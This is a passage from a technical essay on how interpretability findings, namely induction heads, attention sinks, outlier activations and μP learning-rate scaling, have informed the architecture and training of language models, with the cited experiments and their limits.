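The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At the final "red", it attends to the token whose record is "red", which is "fox" at position 2, and copies it, making the model more likely to predict "fox". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

A transformer normally needs two layers to recall that "fox" followed "red", because a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The model therefore cannot store "fox comes next" at the first "red". One layer has to record "red" at the position of "fox" before another layer can look for it.

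Copying can also make a model's predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does. After induction heads formed, a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there because it predicted "Dursley" again.

### Whether models learn from context this way

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured learning from context by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of log probability. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models had no induction heads and never learned much from context.

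Both changes might have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers. To test this, the researchers changed how attention works. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies a value from the tokens whose keys match. In the changed models, each key was a mixture of the token's own key and the previous token's:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}.$$

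Training set $s$, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. When $s$ is near 0, "fox" carries the key of "red", and a single head can perform induction. If induction heads caused the jump, one-layer models with this change should learn from context, and deeper models should do so earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues found both effects. The finding therefore passes the tests of prediction and setting, because they used it to predict the effects of a change in architecture.

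They also switched off induction heads in small models. In those with attention but no MLPs, almost all the learning from context disappeared. They did not do this in their full-scale models, where the evidence was mostly correlational and came from only about 15 points in training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in somewhat larger models. On synthetic sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance without their induction heads, and one with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence for one artificial task, but "learning from context" also includes abilities like working out how to translate from a few examples, which may need other mechanisms.

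Training conditions may affect how soon the circuit appears. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time the circuit took to form grew with the square of the context length. They studied a minimal task and a modified transformer, so a builder would have to check the rule before using it to plan a full-size training run.

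Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) noted that few researchers had used the analysis of induction heads to modify transformers. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, they took the design idea further by mixing each token's key with the previous token's key, and doing the same for values. This adds four learned numbers per head. In a test of recall with 8,000 possible tokens, one layer of this kind learned the task perfectly, and faster than two ordinary layers. It did not help with memorising which token follows a fixed pair of tokens. This fits the mechanism, since that task doesn't require looking anything up in the context.

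Xu and colleagues then trained models with 2.9 and 19 billion weights and reported better performance or faster learning than with ordinary attention. The large runs are difficult to repeat because the training data are private. Still, the work is about as direct a route from a circuit to a design as anyone has reported.

### The limits of a fixed-size memory

Recall matters even more in architectures meant to replace attention. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every token it has read, so the work for each new token grows with the length of the text. State-space models and linear attention instead keep a summary of fixed size, called the state. In a basic state-space model, the state $s_t$ after token $t$ is

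$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t,$$

where $x_t$ represents the new token, $A$ controls what the model keeps from the old state and $B$ controls what it adds. The work per token stays the same however long the text is, but the state has to hold everything that the model will need later.

There is a minimum size for such a state. Suppose that a text assigns an arbitrary token to each of 1,000 names, and the model must later give the right token for any name. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, each assignment carries $\log_2 8{,}192 = 13$ bits of information, so the whole list carries

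$$1{,}000 \times 13 = 13{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

There are $2^{13{,}000}$ possible lists. A state with fewer than 13,000 bits has fewer possible settings, so at least two different lists must leave the model in the same state. The model will then give the same answers for both, and some of those answers will be wrong. Training cannot prevent this unless the model can read the text again or the values follow a pattern.

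A builder can use this bound to reject a state that is too small, but having enough bits does not guarantee good recall. A single 64 × 64 table of 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, five times what the example needs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, concluded that current linear models have far larger states than their tasks require, and that these models do badly at long chains of reasoning because errors build up as they compress and retrieve information.

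In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two small tests from the work on induction heads to find out what state-space models lacked. In the first, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the second, associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and had to answer "2". The researchers designed a new layer, H3, to pass these tests.

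The H3 layer combines a short memory of the last few tokens with a long-term memory. When 3 follows "a" in the text, the short memory detects the preceding "a", and the layer stores 3 in the long-term memory. When "a" appears again, the layer outputs the stored 3. This closely resembles the two steps of an induction head, although Fu and colleagues justified the design by pointing to what older models failed to do.

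They also trained larger versions on ordinary text and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity on text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
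| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, while the better of the older models was 3.4 points behind. But the tests did not rank every design correctly, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces at recall and did worse on text. With two attention layers (last column), Gated State Spaces did almost as well as H3 and better than the transformer, so a builder willing to keep a little attention had much less need for H3.

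### What Mamba took from induction heads

Mamba is probably the best-known state-space model for language. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* credits induction heads with "directly influencing" the design of Mamba's selective state updates. In older state-space models, $A$ and $B$ stayed the same for every token. Mamba computes $B$ and some other settings from the current token, so it can store a name and ignore a filler word.

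In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) attribute this idea to "intuition based on important synthetic tasks". One is selective copying, in which a model must remember certain tokens spaced unevenly among irrelevant ones. A model that treats every token the same way has trouble with this task. The other is the induction-head task, for which they cite Olsson and colleagues.

The claim of influence is therefore true, but Gu and Dao mainly borrowed a behavioural test. Their argument for selective updates does not depend on how two attention heads divide the work, and someone who had never looked inside a transformer could have written the same tests. Selective copying adapts an older copying task, and associative recall had been a research problem for decades. The form of the update drew on gates in earlier recurrent networks. Speed had also held the idea back. A model with fixed settings can process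 a whole sequence efficiently as a convolution, a weighted sum over earlier tokens, but a model with selective updates cannot, so Gu and Dao had to write a new algorithm to make it fast enough.

Research on transformer internals provided a reason to think that such a simple test mattered for language in general. Without that reason, a model builder might have treated the test as one puzzle among many.

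The circuit may have more strongly influenced another part of Mamba, the short convolution that mixes each token with its neighbours. This convolution goes back to the short memory in H3 and does a similar job to the first of the circuit's two attention heads. When Allen-Zhu removed it from Mamba2, performance fell to that of a much simpler linear-attention model. The selective updates may therefore deserve less credit than they usually get.

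### How much of the gap recall explains

Models could get perfect scores on the early recall tests and still lag behind transformers on ordinary text. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, investigated why by training 17 models on the same data. They looked for places where a model could predict a token by recalling an earlier phrase. For example, a text might explain that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries" and later repeat "Hakuna Matata means no". A model with good recall will predict "worries".

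To find such tokens automatically, they picked out those that completed a repeated pair of tokens, leaving out pairs that were common in the training data. These made up only 6.4% of the text. The share of the performance gap that they explained is

$$\frac{\text{extra loss per recall token} \times \text{number of recall tokens}}{\text{extra loss per token overall} \times \text{number of tokens}}.$$

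On average, recall explained 82% of the gap. For Hyena, an architecture based on long convolutions, it explained the whole gap. At the smallest size in the main comparison, Hyena's perplexity on recall tokens was 5.00, compared with 2.16 for the transformer, but on all other tokens Hyena was slightly better, at 12.28 compared with the transformer's 12.45. The share varied a lot between architectures, and was only about 40% for a simpler convolutional model. The method also misses looser kinds of recall, such as matching a phrase to a synonym.

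Greater size did not make up for Hyena's weakness at recall. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted the recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

The older tests were too easy to reveal the problem. Each sequence had one question, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues replaced them with multi-query associative recall, which has many questions per sequence, at varying distances from their answers, and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Attention models solved it using 64 numbers to represent each token at every length tried, up to 512 tokens. Models based on convolutions needed at least as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the text, because their filters are fixed after training while the distance between a question and its answer changes with every text.

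This diagnosis suggested adding attention only where a model has to recall something. The researchers put three attention layers into a convolutional model and compared different ways of choosing the tokens that could use them. These are the perplexities for models with about 360 million weights:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
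| Convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| With attention at all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Attention at repeated tokens closed most of the gap, while attention at random tokens made the model worse. This is strong evidence that the diagnosis was right, and it came from measuring errors on text rather than examining activations.

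However, using the three layers at every token worked better still, even on tokens that did not repeat a phrase, so attention must do something useful besides exact recall. Restricting attention saved less than 1% of the computation for texts of 2,048 tokens, which would have given a builder little reason to restrict it. The saving would be larger for longer texts.

### Hybrids and Canon layers at scale

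Some large models now combine attention with a fixed-size memory. Falcon-H1, released in May 2025 with up to 32 billion weights, uses Mamba2 alongside full attention. Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025 with 80 billion weights, combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, a linear model that can correct what it has already stored. Someone designing a model based on the recall results would choose this mixture, but a company could also arrive at it by trial and error, so these models don't prove that the research led to them.

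Allen-Zhu looked for a cheaper way to do the first step of recall. Using attention to move information to the next token is wasteful, because attention compares a token with everything before it. A Canon layer instead adds a weighted sum of the current token's activations and those of the three tokens before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}.$$

Here $i$ counts back from the current token, and $\odot$ multiplies each number in a list by its own weight. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed lists of 128 numbers per token. With a Canon layer, 16 were enough, the same as for a two-layer transformer.

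Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers on five synthetic tasks, including one in which the model had to follow a chain of links without writing down the steps. Ordinary transformers scored close to zero on chains of four links, while those with Canon layers scored above 50% on chains of eight. The differences were much harder to see in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens of real text. At that scale, changing the random starting weights or the order of the data could move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 percentage points.

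In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens to test whether the gains would hold at a larger scale. The largest runs cost roughly $100,000 each. In all four comparisons of transformers, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks. At 8 billion weights, Canon layers raised the average from 66.9 to 67.7 and the MMLU exam score from 60.6 to 62.4. The model with them needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same MMLU score, and each training step took about 2% to 3% longer.

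The synthetic tests therefore predicted the direction of the effect, but a builder could not have used them to work out its size, because a model that follows chains twice as long does not score twice as well on an exam. The transformers with Canon layers also used less of the usual positional encoding, so the measured gain is the combined effect of both changes.

Another prediction held for linear models. Gated DeltaNet did better than simple gated linear attention at every size without Canon layers, but with them the simple model caught up and also beat Mamba2. Allen-Zhu suggests that the more complicated memory updates may mainly have been mixing neighbouring tokens, which a Canon layer does directly. If so, designers can remove much of that complexity.

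Linear models still had trouble with recall even when they matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. Every linear model did worse than transformers of the same size when asked for a birth year stated somewhere in 500 tokens of text. Allen-Zhu thinks this weakness may be the real reason hybrids keep attention. A builder who compared only benchmark averages would have chosen the linear model and discovered the problem later.

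Experiments on real text could not confirm the improvement in following chains. In the simplest test, three statements gave people's birth years, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50% without other text, but adding 500 tokens of background removed most of that advantage. Allen-Zhu recommends including such problems in the training data from an early stage. Until someone does this at scale, the largest gains from the synthetic tasks are only a prediction for models trained on real text.

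One researcher designed the synthetic tasks and the Canon layers and ran both sets of experiments, so independent tests would be valuable. The code and results are public. Short convolutions have since been added to two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin, in somewhat different places, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same model with and without them.

Researchers also probably didn't need to know about induction heads to find this design. Canon layers grew out of an earlier experiment in which averaging the preceding tokens worked surprisingly well. In 2021, an automated search that used no knowledge of network internals had already produced Primer, a transformer variant that applies short convolutions to queries, keys and values. The induction circuit gives a good explanation of why mixing neighbouring tokens helps, and it led Xu and colleagues to a similar change,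 but only after Primer.

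## Attention sinks and outlier activations

Many attention heads in a language model give most of their attention to the first token of the text, even when it is an unimportant word. In the same models, a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. Both patterns made it harder for engineers to run models with less memory and computation, and both have led developers to change how they run and build them.

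### Heads that stare at the first token, and a few enormous numbers

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) averaged the attention patterns of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences. The heads in the first two layers attended mostly to recent tokens, but in all later layers they attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. The researchers called such a token an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a model with 15 billion weights. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

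Sun, Chen and colleagues described the second oddity in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). When they ran LLaMA2-7B on a short text, a middle layer produced about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2. Up to four were enormous, and the largest was 2,622. These massive activations always appeared in the same two places in a token's list of numbers, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They arose suddenly in layer 2 and hardly changed until layer 30.

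Setting just these four massive activations to zero in layer 2 cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing four ordinary activations did no harm. When the massive activations were instead set to their average over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model needs these activations to be large, but they carry almost no information about the text, so they work like constants.

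An earlier paper, *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), reported a different kind of large activation, called an outlier feature. In the big models it studied, a few places in the list held values of around 60 at most tokens, not just at one or two. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the two kinds never occupied the same places in the two Llama models they checked, so an explanation of one may not cover the other.

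### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

An attention head gives each token a score $x_i$ and turns the scores into shares with a function called softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The shares always add up to one, and none is ever exactly zero. Suppose that a head looks for an earlier mention of a name, and the text has none. If it scores all 100 tokens at 0, each gets 1%, and the head adds an average of irrelevant information to the model's running sum. If it scores the first token at 8 and the rest at 0, the first token gets

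$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 99} = \frac{2{,}981}{3{,}080} \approx 97\%.$$

The head then adds almost nothing if the value it copies from the first token is close to zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's values are unusually small. Its keys are small too, but they align so well with later tokens' queries that the first token still gets a high attention score.

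The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later token can attend to it. To test whether its position matters rather than its meaning, Xiao, Tian and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Llama-2-13B still attended to the line breaks and predicted the text almost as well as with the original tokens.

The 2026 paper *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* tests the role of the sum more directly. It proves that softmax attention needs a sink to do well on a task where the model should act only at a trigger token. A one-layer model trained on this task put nearly all its attention on the first position at all non-trigger tokens. A model using a function whose shares need not add up to one did about as well and formed no sink. This is good evidence for the explanation, although the task is artificial and the model tiny.

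In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) extended the explanation to large activations. In BERT, an older language model, more than 97% of the outliers they recorded were at full stops, commas and a marker that separates pieces of text. In the outlier-linked heads they examined, most of the attention went to these tokens, and the values there were small. The researchers proposed that for a head to do nothing, its scores must be far enough apart to produce some attention shares close to zero. A step called normalisation rescales the activations before they reach the head, so an earlier layer has to produce a very large activation to keep the scores far apart. Because softmax never gives a share of exactly zero, training keeps increasing that activation.

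### Whether one oddity causes the other

Within a single forward pass, massive activations usually appear before attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the two tokens with massive activations starting in layer 3, just after those activations appear. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found a gap of two layers between the two in GPT-2, one layer in Pythia, and none in Llama.

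Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how outlier activations could lead to attention sinks. One or two early layers add huge values to a token's activations, and layers near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values. In between, normalisation divides each token's activations by their overall size. If a couple of them are in the thousands, this shrinks the others to almost nothing, and the token looks nearly the same in every text. Attention heads can then learn to recognise it, whatever word it is.

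During training, attention sinks may in turn make massive activations grow. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their training signals converge on it, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that this pressure increases the massive activations. Consistent with this, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which weakening the signal suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place.

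Several other experiments produced sinks without massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports a change to attention that made the sink stronger and the activations much smaller. Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed the massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text, and concluded that the two occur together largely because of how developers build transformers. A developer who removes one therefore can't assume that the other will disappear.

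### Keeping the first four tokens

Because a transformer keeps every token's keys and values, a chatbot that runs all day will eventually run out of memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits memory use, but Llama-2-13B also needed the first few tokens to predict well. Xiao, Tian and colleagues tested it on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 5,158, which means its predictions were useless. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40.

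In the softmax example, if the engineer deletes the first token, the other 99 tokens receive 100% of the attention instead of 3%, and the head adds about 30 times as much irrelevant information.

This method, StreamingLLM, kept several families of models stable over 4 million tokens and ran up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the recent text for every new token. It does not lengthen the model's memory, because the model can't use the tokens it has dropped. Keeping the first four tokens reduced perplexity from 3,360 to 9.59 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 17.90 to 12.12 in Falcon-7B.

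An engineer could have found this fix by trial and error, but the explanation also led to a new prediction. The researchers suspected that models relied on several first tokens because their training texts had no consistent opening token. If so, a model trained with one should need to keep only that token. They trained small models of 160 million weights, and the prediction was right, though the improvement was small. With a learned token at the start of every training text, keeping that token alone gave a perplexity of 18.01, and keeping more did not help. An ordinary model scored 18.49 with one first token and 18.05 with two.

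### Making 8-bit arithmetic work

Developers usually store each number in a model in 16 bits, so a model with 175 billion weights takes at least 350 gigabytes. Using 8 bits halves this and can make the arithmetic faster. The conversion, called quantisation, replaces each number with a whole number of steps between −127 and 127. The size of a step is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{largest absolute value}}{127}.$$

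If the largest activation is 60, a step is 60/127, or about 0.47. Anything smaller than half a step, about 0.24, rounds to zero, including an activation of 0.2. If the largest activation is 1, a step is about 0.008, and 0.2 rounds to 25 steps, or 0.197. One outlier can therefore erase much of the information in the other activations.

Dettmers and colleagues found that 8-bit conversion began to fail in models with about 6.7 billion weights, the size at which outlier features spread to every layer. A text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outliers, but in models of up to 13 billion weights they occurred in at most seven feature dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while doing the same to seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

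They multiplied the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and everything else, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8. A model with 13 billion weights had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 after ordinary 8-bit conversion, and 12.45 again with this method. Separating the outliers slowed the method down.

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, kept all the large multiplications in 8 bits by rescaling. A layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so dividing one and multiplying the other by the same number leaves the result unchanged. For each place $j$ in the list, their usual choice was

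$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{\max|X_j|}{\max|W_j|}},$$

where $X_j$ are the activations there and $W_j$ the weights they meet. Suppose that the largest activation is 60 and the largest weight 0.6. Then $s_j = 10$, and both maximums become 6. The product is still 36, but if no other activation is larger, the activation step shrinks from 0.47 to about 0.05. The weights become harder to round, which is why the method doesn't shift the whole problem on to them.

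SmoothQuant kept OPT-175B's average accuracy at 71.1%, compared with 71.6% in 16 bits and 32.3% after ordinary 8-bit conversion. An earlier method that gave each token its own quantization step size reached only 31.7%, because nearly every token contains outliers. SmoothQuant also ran up to 1.56 times as fast as the 16-bit model, while LLM.int8() was usually slower than the 16-bit model.

Neither method depends on knowing why the outliers exist. The method of Dettmers and colleagues relies on outliers staying in a few places. Xiao, Lin and colleagues also needed the size of the outliers in each place to vary little from token to token, so that one fixed divisor works for every text. These plain observations were enough for design because engineers could already predict an outlier's effect from the rounding formula.

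### Giving heads another way to do nothing

Bondarenko and colleagues used their explanation to design networks that would not need outliers. Their first design, clipped softmax, stretches the attention shares slightly and sets any that fall below zero to zero. With their best setting, any share below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. In BERT, this cut the largest activation from 735 to about 20, and perplexity after 8-bit conversion fell from 1,294 to about 4.5, close to its full-precision value. Cutting off the top of the range instead did not help, as expected if heads produce outliers to bring shares to zero.

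However, clipped softmax raised the perplexity of the 8-bit OPT-125M from 21.2 to 37.2, and the researchers could not explain why. Their second design, gated attention, worked on both. It multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token, so the network can switch the head off. On OPT-1.3B, the gate reduced the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still far above the 16-bit version's 12.2.

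Another approach is to give heads an artificial sink. gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models, adds a learned number $s$ for each head:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^s + \sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the share of attention that goes to $s$ without scaling up the rest. If $s$ is 8 and all 100 tokens score 0, the tokens together get only about 3% of the attention. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to Evan Miller's 2023 proposal to add 1 to the denominator, which is the same as fixing $s$ at 0.

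*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b gives its learned sink 34% to 48% of total attention. In a 124-million-parameter model trained with the same kind of sink, the first token's share fell to 0.5%. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found massive activations and attention to the first token in gpt-oss-20b, mostly in the middle layers. The paper suggests that the model still needs the first token as a source of constants, because the learned sink absorbs attention without adding anything to the output. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 a learned sink that also had a learned value, the massive activations disappeared and the model performed as well as before. This supports the suggestion, but GPT-2 is small and differs from gpt-oss-20b in many other ways.

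The largest study of gates comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, using models with 15 billion weights (of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token) and 1.7 billion. These are results for the larger model after training on 400 billion tokens:

| Gate | Largest activation (average over layers) | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
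| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each head's output, one number per activation | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On each head's output, one number per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared between heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values, before attention mixes them | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, unable to close below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

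The pattern fits the explanation well. The sink nearly vanishes when each head can close its own gate based on the current token, and it remains when the gate cannot close. Gating the values almost removes the massive activations but leaves much of the sink, which is further evidence that the two can occur separately.

Making it easier to do nothing is only part of the benefit of gating, because the gate that cannot close still achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the gate adding a non-linearity between two multiplications, which lets the layer represent more kinds of function.

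They also compared the gate with making the model bigger. Adding attention heads with 201 million weights brought perplexity to 5.953, while the gate with one number per head achieved a lower perplexity by adding only 1.6 million. The gate increased running time by less than 2%. It also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without the gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. A builder would also need to allow for extra memory because, as *What Makes Position Zero Special?* points out, the gate adds a layer whose activations are stored during training.

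Results from smaller models are less consistent. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that a gate reduced both attention sinks and outlier activations in Pythia-410M, but the 124-million-weight models in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* still had a sink at the first token with gates alone. The type of gate may matter as much as model size.

Bondarenko and colleagues started with the explanation and built their gate to test it. Qiu and colleagues tried gates in five positions, chose the one that performed best, and then investigated why it worked. Gates had been common in neural networks since the 1990s, so a search like this could be done without knowing about sinks. Other groups have since adopted the gate for the original reason. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses one per head to reduce attention sinks.

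### What sinks are good for

Attention sinks can be useful, so builders should not assume they are defects to remove. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep the information in different tokens from mixing too much as it passes through the layers. They found that context length, model depth and the way developers pack texts together in training all influence the sink. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, sinks also adjust how much each head contributes and let some heads concentrate on nearby words.

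Both papers are compatible with the success of gates, because a gate does the same job in another way. An ablation shows what a finished network relies on, but only training another network can show whether that reliance was necessary. Zeroing four activations destroys LLaMA2-7B, but GPT-2 trained with an explicit substitute never developed such activations and performed no worse. A builder who saw only the ablation could easily have concluded that language models need them.

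Sinks also did little harm at the text lengths for which Qiu and colleagues had trained their models. On a long-text test at 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suspect that the sink adapts badly to the change in how the model encodes position, but have no rigorous explanation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that developers now deploy models with different architectures and much longer contexts, so a builder would have to repeat the comparison before counting on the same gain.

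## Learning rates set from the size of internal changes

The learning rate is the size of each training step. A rate that is too low wastes computing power, and one that is too high may make the error grow instead of shrink. A builder can try a dozen rates on a small model but not on a very large one, so it would help if the small model's best rate also worked for the large model. With ordinary settings, it doesn't. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 activations per layer. The best rate changed by roughly a factor of ten over this range, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest one.

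Greg Yang and Edward Hu had already proposed a remedy called maximal update parametrisation, or μP. It adjusts learning rates and initial weights so that one training step changes the activations by about the same amount at any network width. μP concerns only the size of these changes, and a builder can use it without knowing what any activation represents.

### Why a wider network needs a lower rate

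A unit in a hidden layer multiplies $n$ incoming activations by $n$ weights and adds up the results:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i.$$

Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The sum of $n$ random terms of size 1 is typically only about $\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 16 for 256 terms and 64 for 4,096. Initial weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore give $y$ a size of about 1 at any width.

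The changes from a training step do not cancel like this. If a larger $y$ would reduce the error, the step raises the weights on positive activations and lowers the weights on negative ones, so every term pushes $y$ in the same direction. Most language models train with Adam, a method that rescales the changes so that each weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$. On a similar input, the unit's output then changes by

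$$\Delta y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta w_i x_i \approx n\,\eta\,\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average size of the activations. To keep this change the same at every width, the rate has to fall as $1/n$.

Suppose that the best rate is 0.008 at width 256. At width 4,096, it should be

$$0.008 \times \frac{256}{4{,}096} = 0.0005.$$

If the activations have an average size of 1, one step can change the unit's output by about 2 in either network. With the old rate, the change in the wide network could be about 33, far larger than the initial output of about 1.

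With a lower rate everywhere, a very wide model would hardly learn its embeddings. The embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers. Each number comes from a single weight, not a sum that gains terms as the list gets longer, so the layer's rate should stay the same. μP therefore lowers the rate for the hidden and output weights but not for the embeddings. It also starts the output weights smaller and divides the attention scores by a larger number as the queries and keys get longer.

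Yang, Hu and colleagues checked the rules by measuring how much a transformer's activations changed over the first four training steps. With ordinary settings, the changes in the output and attention scores grew with width, but the changes in the embeddings did not. Under μP, all three changes were about the same size at every width. A builder can run this check in a few training steps to find mistakes in the code before paying for a full run.

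### The original transfer experiments

The researchers then tuned small models and copied the settings to larger ones, with these results:

| Large model | Small model | Cost of tuning | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million weights | 4 million | Same as direct tuning | Median translation score 35.33 | 35.00 with direct tuning |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | About one training run of BERT-large | Loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
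| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of the large model's training | Loss 1.98 | 2.03 with original settings |

Loss is the model's average error in predicting tokens, and lower is better. When the researchers copied settings without μP in the first two cases, training diverged.

For GPT-3, they kept all 32 layers and reduced the width from 4,096 to 256. They trained the small model 467 times with random settings, on 4 or 16 billion tokens, and chose a learning rate of 0.006. The large model then trained on 300 billion tokens and performed about as well on most tasks as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights.

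Some of that gain may have had other causes. The retrained baseline mistakenly used a different position encoding. The μP model also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so the researchers switched it to 32 bits, while the baseline stayed at 16. The experiment shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work, but it doesn't establish how much better they are than GPT-3's original settings.

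μP can also help a builder investigate a failure. When a transformer of width 8,192 diverged in the middle of training, the researchers converted its settings for a model of width 256 and reproduced the divergence there. The small model's attention scores had grown out of control, and they later confirmed the same cause in the large one.

Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, did not transfer well, because their best values depend on both model size and the amount of data. The researchers also warned that transfer might not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

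Many developers have since adopted the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that use versions of μP. It also notes that Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP and that Grok-2's configuration files suggest that it used μP.

### Deeper models and longer training

μP corrects only for width, much as Durand's propeller charts left some effects of size uncorrected. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), researchers tuned the learning rate of a 12-layer network on a small image dataset, then used that rate on ImageNet, a much larger one. The rate worked well for wider networks of the same depth, but a substantially deeper network learned too little. The test also changed the dataset, and μP's inventors had warned that this might spoil the transfer.

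Depth matters because every layer adds its output to the same running sum. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied rules that shrink each layer's output as the number of layers $L$ grows:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + L^{-\alpha} F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Here $F_{\ell}$ is what the layer computes, and the learning rate is proportional to $L^{\alpha-1}$. One step then changes each layer's contribution by an amount proportional to $L^{-\alpha} \times L^{\alpha-1} = 1/L$. The total change over all $L$ layers stays about the same for any $\alpha$, although theory restricts $\alpha$ to values between 0.5 and 1.

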